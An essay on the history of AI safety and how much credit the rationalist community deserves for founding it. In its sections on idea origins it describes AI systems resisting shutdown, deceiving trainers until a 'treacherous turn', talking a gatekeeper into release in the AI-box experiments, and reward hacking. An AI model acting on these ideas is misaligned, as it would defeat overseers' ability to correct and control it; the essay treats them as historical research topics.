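# How much credit rationalists deserve for creating the AI safety field

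## The rationalists, the AI safety field and four meanings of credit

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. Many people in the field worry most about advanced systems escaping human control, and much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The field grew from almost no paid workers in 2000 to about a thousand by 2025, and they disagree about who deserves credit for it. One account credits the rationalists, a community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, together with the small organisation he co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* states as fact that modern alignment "grew from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky". A rival account holds that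 the rationalists were early and vocal, but that machine learning researchers, academic philosophers and wealthy donors built the field. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a version of this view, starting from the claim that safety work by effective altruists is small even compared with a single academic subfield.

Critics as well as admirers tell the founding story. In a recent polemic, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, SE Gyges (2026) accepts that the field began with Yudkowsky and complains that its members have spent years trying to hide this. Much of the disagreement depends on who counts as a rationalist and what credit means.

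### The rationalists and their neighbours

The rationalists, a community with no membership list, take their name from an interest in reasoning well and have no particular connection with the seventeenth-century philosophers who share the label. They write about cognitive bias, probability and decision-making, and many of them took from Yudkowsky the conviction that machines smarter than people could wipe out humanity. According to the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community*, the community existed on blogs before LessWrong opened in 2009. It is also active offline, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area.

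Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Its early members concentrated on malaria bednets and deworming programmes. Transformer reports that the movement now directs tens of billions of dollars in grants, counts AI among its chief concerns and dominates the AI safety field. The two communities share many members, but the rationalists, unlike effective altruists, mostly did not organise themselves. *Rationality, EA and being a movement*, a forum post comparing them, credits the rationalists with founding MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning in workshops. EA had a central body to build the movement, conferences with waiting lists, groups at the most prominent universities and the backing of a multi-billion-dollar funder.

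They also disagreed about AI. A commenter on *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, described effective altruists as wealthy, ambitious people who "significantly disagreed with MIRI" but made the effort to understand it. So a grant from an effective altruist does not automatically count as a rationalist contribution. But such grants are hard to exclude entirely, because the rationalist community supplied EA with some of its members. *What role should LW play in AI safety* lists "a significant number of recruits for EA" among the ways LessWrong has helped the field, along with donations, a place for discussion and the people whom the community persuaded to take up safety research.

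Longtermism is the moral view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. It isn't a community. Many effective altruists are longtermists, and so are some academic philosophers who are neither effective altruists nor rationalists.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is hard to classify as either an academic or a rationalist. He made his career in a university and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, but he also co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which includes a chapter by Yudkowsky. When MIRI surveyed earlier writing on the subject on its blog in 2013, it referred to a single "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition", a phrase that *Timeline of AI safety* repeats.

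Paul Christiano is even harder to classify. He was active on LessWrong from 2010 and was doing significant alignment research by 2013, including papers in MIRI's mathematical style. He then worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Counting him as a rationalist gives the rationalists part of the credit for one of the main training methods behind ChatGPT, while counting him as a machine learning researcher makes him evidence for the other side. Both labels are accurate, so a tally by affiliation either counts him twice or picks one label arbitrarily.

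### From the Singularity Institute to the warnings of 2023

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For its first six years, the institute's official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its mission only gradually became reducing the risk from unfriendly machines, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Counting 2000 as the first year of the safety field is therefore a little generous.

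In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog on which Yudkowsky wrote at length about reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky's posts became the initial content of LessWrong in 2009. From 2010 to 2015 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction serial. According to *Timeline of the rationality community*, several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the institute through the serial.

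MIRI and its founder came first, and the rationalist community grew up around them. The institute is six years older than Overcoming Bias and nine years older than LessWrong, and in its early years it was part of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to improve or transcend the human condition through technology. The post on LessWrong's role repeats a common mistake when it credits the wider rationalist community as the one "out of which MIRI arose".

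The institute sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University and took its present name in 2013. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument about uncontrollable AI to a wide audience, came out in 2014. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, opened the same year. In 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico brought people with these worries together with established AI researchers. OpenAI launched that year with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

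Funding and company staff came to AI safety between 2015 and 2017. Around this time, DeepMind set up a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, and OpenAI's safety work accelerated in 2016. Open Philanthropy, which has since become the field's largest philanthropic funder and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. The following year it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that research in this period turned partly from MIRI's abstract theory to experiments on machine learning systems, with Christiano and Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, among the leading figures.

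OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and public warnings followed within months. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and several leading AI researchers endorsed other warnings. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England, and the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes.

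### What counts as the field, and how many people work in it

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two conceptions of the field in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under the broad one, the Safety Conception, AI safety consists of all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems, including work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. Under the narrow one, the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. They find that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked but follow the narrow one in practice, treating work on bias or privacy as marginal.

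Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the broad sense, because the field's boundary affects who collaborates with whom and whom politicians treat as an expert. But the history they give favours the rationalists. They write that the narrow sense is as old as the phrase "AI safety", though their only support for this is one quotation from MIRI, and they describe MIRI as influential in the field's development. A narrower definition is bound to make the rationalists' share look larger, since they did hardly any of the early work on bias or privacy.

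The two senses also correspond to a social division. In an analysis of 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, over 80% of collaborations were within either the safety community or the ethics community.

The AI safety field, in something close to the narrow sense, had roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, compared with about 400 in 2022. Some 600 were in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The total comes from adding up estimated staff at organisations with a known interest in safety, and people at those organisations soon found errors in both directions. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 counted, and pointed out that the count omits academics who do safety research under another name. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme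 Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. The total is probably too low, and it is now old. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

MIRI itself is now a small part of the field, according to the same count, which lists its technical research as having ended in 2024 and its remaining staff as five people in advocacy. Of the 620 people in technical research, eight work at other groups on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners in which MIRI specialised. Anthropic has 40 people in the same table, and the British government's institute has 50. If today's field descends from the rationalists, it does so mainly through people, money and general ideas, since few researchers continue MIRI's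 programme.

### Four things people mean by credit

People who argue over how much credit rationalists deserve often mean different things by "credit". Priority is credit for stating an idea first. Causal contribution is credit for helping to produce a result.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had the idea behind AI safety early but, as far as the record goes, did little to bring about the field. In 1960 he published an article on the moral and technical consequences of automation. Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2016 that Wiener had clearly stated the central problem: people may set loose an optimising process that is more intelligent than they are, has badly specified objectives and cannot be taken back. This gives him a very strong claim to priority, forty years ahead of the Singularity Institute. But *Timeline of AI safety* lists no organisation devoted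 to the problem before 2000, and its link from Wiener to Yudkowsky is a similarity that a commentator noticed in 2013. Wiener may have influenced people who influenced the founders.

The rationalists are in nearly the opposite position. Their claim to have come first can be challenged by pointing to Wiener and others, but their causal contribution is hard to deny. Donors found MIRI through Yudkowsky's fiction, and according to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers say his writings were formative in their decision to join the field. The evidence about donors is stronger because donations leave records. Researchers' accounts of why they joined depend on memory, and those who came to the subject another way have less reason to give one.

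Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contributor. It can be close to zero even for someone who clearly helped cause the outcome. If two neighbours call the fire brigade about the same fire, taking away either call changes nothing, because the other was enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and formal rules such as the Shapley value exist partly to divide credit in such cases. The Shapley value averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. A sceptical commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* argued that ideas about dangerous superintelligence had spread through popular culture, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings after the recent progress in language models even if no AI safety movement had existed.

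Some defenders of the rationalists concede part of this. In *evalu's shortform* on LessWrong, evalu credited Yudkowsky and the other early members with "a huge counterfactual impact", but found it easy to imagine somebody else taking up AI safety. evalu thought the early members added a habit of careful thinking that kept able people from drifting into whatever was popular. That claim is narrower than saying they founded the field, and harder to test. One reply was that the culture had mostly attracted people who already cared about good reasoning. Another was that subcultures commonly think themselves unusually virtuous, so members should discount the feeling in their own case. A third was that the early movers deserved thanks and that "the baton has rightfully been passed".

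Finally, credit can mean merit, which depends on whether the contribution was good. In *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen called the influence of effective altruism and the rationality community "truly remarkable" and thought it deserved respect whether or not one agreed with them. He was responding to Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of LessWrong, who felt that their community had had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning how soon powerful AI would arrive. Cowen accepted the observation but said he would judge the effect differently. People who fear the technology see its earlier arrival as a harm, so the two sides could agree on the size of the rationalists' influence and still disagree about whether they deserved praise for it.

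*Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a milder worry about merit. It gives the small group that first drew attention to the issue full credit for doing so, since otherwise "there might be no conversation to speak of", but argues that recruiting from so few sources left a field whose members are likely to make the same mistakes. Ngo makes the more serious charge that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a great deal to advance AI capabilities while justifying their work as safety. If he is right, giving the rationalists more causal credit may also mean giving them more of the blame.

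However, blame requires the same evidence as credit, and it is just as hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good sample dialogues instead of with human feedback. Ngo finds this implausible and cites OpenAI's finding that raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. This is good evidence that human feedback made models more pleasant to use, but it does not show how much later the AI boom would have come without it.

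## Who first stated the central ideas

Priority is the easiest kind of credit to check because most of the original texts survive, and MIRI did some of the checking itself. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute at the time, compiled a timeline, ending in 1993, of ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk (*AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). He did this partly because it could "reduce unwarranted hero worship", and he concluded that the ideas had changed and multiplied over many decades as people passed them on. But he was looking for forerunners of beliefs his colleagues already held, so his timeline is better evidence of who came first than of what else the older writers had in mind.

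### Losing control of machines

The oldest of the ideas is that people may build machines they cannot stop or correct. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and recommended destroying all of them. Alan Turing, who referred to Butler, brought the idea into computer science. In a lecture to a Manchester society, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), he said that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to each other and would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He expected them to take control at some stage but said little about how they would do it.

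In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described how a machine that learns can be dangerous without being cleverer than people in general, because it may act faster than they can understand what it is doing. His example was a program that learned to play checkers and could beat the person who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of training. An off switch doesn't help if the operators realize too late that they need to use it. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because their limbs send back no information about their position.

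Dafoe and Russell's summary of Wiener, which describes a process more intelligent than its makers, makes him sound a little more modern than he was. But he did expect the danger to grow as machines became more intelligent. He saw the same problem in slavery, where an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but nobody can be completely both.

In 1970 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, considered the objection that people could always cut the machine's power. He wrote that a very intelligent machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should monitor the machine's "motivation". He also called for an association to study the subject, and hoped for a thorough discussion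 of safeguards by 1980.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confining a superintelligent machine would fail. A mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Yudkowsky acted out this scenario in his AI-box experiments, playing an AI that tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. *Timeline of AI safety* records that he succeeded twice in 2002 and again in 2005. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers. By then fiction had already brought the fear of rebellious machines to a larger audience than any essay could, from the play *R.U.R.* in 1920 to *The Terminator* in 1984.

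### The intelligence explosion

A machine that is good enough at designing machines can design a better one, which can design a better one still. John von Neumann came close to this idea in lectures in 1949, when he said that machines above a certain level of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". I. J. Good applied the idea to intelligence in 1959 and gave it its standard form in 1965. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

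Later retellings have sometimes omitted that proviso, but Good meant it. He had already said in the 1959 version that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, credits Vinge's 1993 essay with popularising the word "singularity", which von Neumann had used in the 1950s for a point at which technical progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. Vinge drew on Good and added the possibility of human extinction. Others used the word without sharing his alarm, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to a singularity in 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both Kurzweil and Vinge on the "visionary fringe" or beyond it.

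The rationalists came late to the idea of self-improving AI and mostly argued about how fast the improvement would happen. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on Overcoming Bias in 2008 whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later used some of the same terms, such as "overhang", meaning unused resources that an AI could suddenly exploit.

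### Why intelligence need not bring good goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, would therefore not necessarily be kind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about this in December 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for transhumanists. Bostrom defended the idea, and Yudkowsky, who later founded MIRI, opposed it.

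Yudkowsky, then 19, held that a superintelligence would work out for itself what was right. Bostrom was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that recognising the good is different from wanting to do it. He wanted designers to give a superintelligence strong moral drives, linked to a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted to program an AI to look for correct moral answers rather than accept its makers'. He thought it would be immoral to make sure that the machines were kind to humans, and he put the chance of reaching paradise by coercing an AI at 1%.

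Bostrom (1998) replied a day later that people had to define a moral system that valued their survival and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He admitted that getting the system wrong might be disastrous. The next day, in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, Bostrom (1998) told another list member that the trick was to choose the machine's values wisely instead of coercing it, since nobody needs police if nobody wants to commit crimes. By February, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, was praising Bostrom's imagined AIs as "reasonably alien", though he still insisted that he could write an AI with no initial goals at all.

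These emails are evidence against the view that *Superintelligence* just repackaged Yudkowsky's ideas, but they don't prove that Bostrom had the idea first. The Extropians list opened in 1991, and according to Muehlhauser, many important new ideas came up there in discussions that subscribers had agreed to keep private until 1998.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the careful version of the idea and named it the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We may call the man irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom also found support in David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, so part of the idea is older than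 computers. The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom warned that it does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a humane one.

### Goals that almost any agent would pursue

An agent with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running, protect that goal and gather resources. These are called convergent instrumental goals. Good's machine, which arranges to have friendly operators, already has one of them. The computer worm in Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1* learns two, preserving itself and acquiring resources.

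Omohundro turned such cases into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume the following year. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of an earlier presentation he had given, applied the argument to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot can change its own software, it will try to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps in every future game. A careless change might alter its goal, so it will also try to state the goal clearly and protect it.

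It will also try to remove contradictions from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Omohundro used a theorem from economics to argue that an agent can avoid this sort of loss only by acting as if it were maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's score weighted by its probability. The robot will resist being switched off, because then it could not play chess. It will also take energy and matter so that it can play more, without caring whom it hurts. He said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

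Omohundro thanked Carl Shulman, who had been the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's 2005 AI-box game, for comments that led to additions to the paper. He also credited Shulman with an exception to the rule that agents protect their goals. In a conflict, an agent might make itself want revenge even when taking it would harm the agent, and show this to its opponent as a deterrent. People from Yudkowsky's circle were helping to work out the argument before LessWrong existed.

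Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it, because a lower chance of winning also makes cooperation more attractive. Bostrom's 2012 paper called Omohundro's work pioneering and then corrected it. He disliked the word "drive" because people can have good reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it. He also doubted that every agent has a strong reason to become fully consistent, since an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker but has little to lose if it never bets.

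In a footnote, Bostrom applies the argument even to an AI that has to make just 32 paperclips. It might still seek unlimited resources, because it could always use more of them to recheck its count. In 2014, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh) examined Omohundro's paper as one of five famous predictions, alongside the Dartmouth conference where AI got its name. Two years later, MIRI researchers put the argument into a mathematical model.

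### Telling a machine what people value

In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots ordered to guard men from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Norbert Wiener warned that real machines could also cause harm by following their instructions. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation. He compared such machines to the genies and talismans of folklore, which grant wishes literally, and warned people against giving a machine "merely a colorful imitation" of what they wanted.

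Yudkowsky's 1998 email was wrong about morality by his own later standards, but it described this problem well. He challenged Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a rule so rigid that it would keep people alive for ever and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, went further. He considered a sceptic who says that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the solar system into computers and exterminate humanity on the way. Yudkowsky observed that everyone who hears this story knows at once that the AI's behaviour would be unfriendly, because of complexity in their own heads that no one-paragraph definition contains. He saw the designer's job as building an AI that understands this complexity and follows its programmers' intentions even where they have described those intentions badly.

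Yudkowsky's argument is an advance on Wiener, who told people to be sure of the purpose they put into the machine. If Yudkowsky was right, no amount of care with the wording will be enough. He also ruled out any solution that relied on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because such a solution would fail as the AI improved.

Yudkowsky's proposed remedies have lasted less well. In 2004 he suggested "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Burden et al. point out that he left open how much agreement this would take, and report that he now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. Good had made a related suggestion in 1982, to build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics. Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of the problem in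 a 2003 paper, where he described an AI that has the goal of making paperclips and turns the Earth into a factory for them.

### Corrigibility and deceptive alignment

A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Good and Omohundro had already explained why a machine might resist this. In 2015 Nate Soares and other MIRI researchers, with a colleague from Oxford, introduced the term and analysed what goals would make a machine accept correction or shutdown. According to Burden et al.'s summary, designers cannot find a satisfactory value for the AI to place on having its off button pressed. If the value is too low, the AI will prevent people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the AI will misbehave until somebody has to press it. If the value is set exactly between these, the AI loses nothing by being shut down, so it can take large risks and let people switch it off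 whenever those risks go badly. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) brought the off-switch problem to general readers.

A deceptively aligned AI behaves well in training because it expects this to serve some other goal later. Ryan's worm fakes its own death to gain power in secret. Bostrom ended his 2012 paper with an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people until destroying them would produce more digits. In *Superintelligence* he called this change in behavior the "treacherous turn".

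Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, one of them at MIRI, introduced the term "deceptive alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They explained how an AI could end up with a bad goal that nobody chose, whereas Bostrom had shown what an AI with such a goal might do. Training selects a model for its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that had learned the wrong goal, and understood that it was in training, would have a reason to act as if it had the right one until it was no longer at risk of being modified.

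### From Friendly AI to alignment

Yudkowsky introduced "Friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's original goal. He defined it as AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He did not mean that the machine would have anything like a human instinct for friendship.

Machine ethics was an older rival to the rationalists' approach to AI safety. The science journalist Mitchell Waldrop proposed it in *AI Magazine* in 1987, arguing that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it. Researchers defined a field under that name at a symposium in 2005.

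The origin of the term "alignment" is less well documented. People in the field usually credit "value alignment" to Russell, who was using it by about 2014, and MIRI published a research agenda that year titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. "Alignment" alone then became the usual term. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as discussing the challenge of aligning machines' goals with people's in 1979, but the word "aligning" is the compilers' own.

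The change of name from "Friendly AI" to "alignment" also changed the subject slightly. A Friendly AI had to be good for humanity, whereas Burden et al. define an aligned AI as one that behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. Under that definition, a company can align a model with its own values.

### Originality and popularisation

| Idea | Earliest statement found | First careful treatment | Who spread it |
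|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Butler 1863; Turing 1951 | Wiener 1960 | Novelists, playwrights and film-makers |
| Intelligence explosion | Von Neumann 1949; Good 1959 | Good 1965 | Vinge 1993 |
| Independence of intelligence and goals | Bostrom 1998, with roots in Hume | Bostrom 2012 | Bostrom 2014 |
| Convergent instrumental goals | Good 1970, in part; Ryan 1977 (novel) | Omohundro 2007 | Bostrom 2014 |
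| Difficulty of specifying values | Williamson 1947 (story); Wiener 1960 | Yudkowsky 2001 | Bostrom 2003 and 2014 |
| Corrigibility | Good 1970, as a problem | Soares and others 2015 | Russell 2019 |
| Deceptive alignment | Ryan 1977 (novel) | Hubinger and others 2019 | Bostrom 2014, as the "treacherous turn" |

A LessWrong commenter who knows Yudkowsky and feels indebted to his writing argued that other people had substantially proposed most of the ideas he spread. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky mainly reframed and popularised them, and that his most original ideas don't look very good. The commenter is right about the earliest statements of these ideas, since no rationalist made any of them unless Bostrom counts as one.

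Yudkowsky did write one of the careful treatments of these ideas and co-wrote another, the paper on corrigibility. People from his circle helped with at least two more. It's also odd to call him mainly a populariser when Bostrom, Vinge and the novelists reached far more of the public. He had fewer readers, but some of them went on to work in the field or fund it. The commenter also praised his gift for inventing terms, but other people coined most of the terms that lasted, and "Friendly AI" has largely gone out of use.

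In *What just happened?*, Ngo defends the rationalist community more than Yudkowsky himself. He concedes that Omohundro's paper and a later one by Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion contain no powerful or surprising results, and that each is a fairly straightforward analysis of an idea that fits in one sentence. But he says no other community could reliably produce such analyses or build on them.

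The record before 2000 mostly supports him. Good returned to the subject repeatedly between 1959 and 1982, but there is no sign that anyone founded the association he proposed. Wiener and Fredkin had no obvious successors either. As late as 2004, the legal scholar Richard Posner was also working alone when he wrote about the risk at some length, apparently without knowing of Bostrom or Yudkowsky. By contrast, within nine years of Omohundro's argument, others had qualified it, restated it philosophically and modeled it mathematically. After going through the older literature, Muehlhauser said he had found no good ideas in it that were new to him.

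But Ngo's claim depends on defining the rationalist community broadly. Omohundro presented his paper at a conference of AI researchers. Bostrom published his in an academic journal and thanked Muehlhauser, several Oxford colleagues and three anonymous referees. If these people count as part of the rationalist community, Ngo's claim is close to true, though much of the credit then goes to Oxford. Otherwise, the rationalists were one of several groups who built on each other's work.

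"Could not" is also a stronger claim than "did not". Machine ethics researchers were publishing their own work on the values of machines, including a 2008 book from Oxford University Press. They were much more interested in how a machine might make moral decisions than in whether it might take over. They are missing from the table partly because it starts from the ideas that today's field considers central, and the rationalists helped decide which ideas those were. One reader complained that Muehlhauser had cherry-picked his timeline by leaving out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the intelligence explosion before 1993. The reader named no one, and replied that people don't bother to criticise an idea until it becomes popular.

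## Safety research in universities and machine learning

Academics outside machine ethics also worried about how machines would behave. Engineers, roboticists and statisticians had long studied how automated systems fail, and some of the work that safety researchers now cite is older than MIRI. If the field developed mainly from this work, the rationalists drew attention to problems that other people were already trying to solve. Research papers are good evidence of where the field came from, because their authors have to say whose results they are using.

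### Older work on safe machines

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics partly to safety engineering, which tries to reduce the harm that engineered systems cause. Safety engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is and recommend changes. But the paper also says that early alignment work had its intellectual roots in Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

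Engineers' methods don't transfer easily to machine learning. Researchers have formally verified the American system that keeps aircraft from colliding, which means proving that it meets a mathematical specification. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is often not feasible for modern learned systems. One reason is that software safety methods assume, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains, that people explicitly programmed the system's control structure, but nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows.

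In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni came closer to the present field with *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)*, in which they asked their colleagues to find a formal version of Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans. They dealt mainly with classical planning, in which a program searches for a series of actions that will achieve a stated goal. Such a program does not avoid damage unless the goal mentions it. They published the paper six years before the Singularity Institute was founded, but Amodei and colleagues, writing two decades later, mention it only as an early appeal and do not build on its methods.

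In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures, which met at Asilomar in California the following February. Its members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, but they wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Leading academics therefore knew about the rationalists' central worry around the time LessWrong opened.

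Meanwhile, researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results, were working on safety because a learning agent has to try actions whose consequences it doesn't know. This is harmless in a video game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. Some researchers changed the agent's objective to give rare disasters more weight than they have in an average. Others confined the agent to situations from which it could recover, or showed it expert demonstrations so that it needed less trial and error. By 2015 there was enough of this work for García and Fernández to publish a comprehensive survey of "safe reinforcement learning" in a machine learning journal.

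Research on adversarial examples also came from mainstream machine learning. These are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a neural network misclassifies them. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in a 2013 paper on the odd properties of neural networks. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then proposed an explanation and a way to train networks to resist them.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

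*Concrete Problems* is a good test of the rival accounts of the field's origins because people cite it for both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say it set the field's early technical agenda, and quote it to support a broad definition of AI safety that is not specific to superintelligence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, present it as the paper that turned the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a research programme.

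"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a machine learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

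Reinforcement learning researchers already knew about the problem of safe exploration. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) called this arguably the most studied problem on its list.

Distributional shift is also an old subject. It occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training, as when a robot that learned its job in a factory uses harsh chemicals in an office. The system may perform badly while its confidence stays high. A standard statistical correction weights each training example by how common it is in the new conditions divided by how common it was in the old ones. This estimates how well the system will do, provided that the right answer for any given input has not changed. Amodei and colleagues also borrowed from econometrics,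 citing work from as early as 1949. Their discussions of distributional shift and safe exploration cite nothing by MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Negative side effects are hard to prevent because designers can't list them all in advance. A robot rewarded only for moving a box, for example, will knock over a vase in its way. For an earlier discussion of this problem, Amodei and colleagues cited *The Mathematics of Reduced Impact*, which Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute posted on LessWrong in 2012. They looked elsewhere for possible solutions. Other researchers had rewarded agents for "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent could influence its surroundings, and Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it instead. They recognised that this penalty could miss large effects, because a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one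 bit of empowerment.

Work on reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, came from several fields. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes. One real case came from research on evolved hardware, where a circuit that was supposed to keep time instead worked as a radio and picked up signals from a nearby computer. Other cases came from online advertising. The most extreme form, in which an agent takes control of its own reward, had mainly interested theorists of artificial general intelligence. They included Daniel Dewey, whose work "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists under the Future of Humanity Institute, and researchers at MIRI, who according to Amodei and colleagues had studied it "at a more philosophical level".

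Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when good judgments are hard to get. A cleaning robot can't ask about every object before throwing it away, so it has to learn from a few careful answers and many signals that are easier to collect. The paper's main proposal for this problem draws heavily on an informal essay from Christiano's blog, *AI Control*, though it also cites a 2014 robotics paper in which people's feedback served as the reward. Whether rationalists get credit for scalable oversight depends largely on whether Christiano counts as one.

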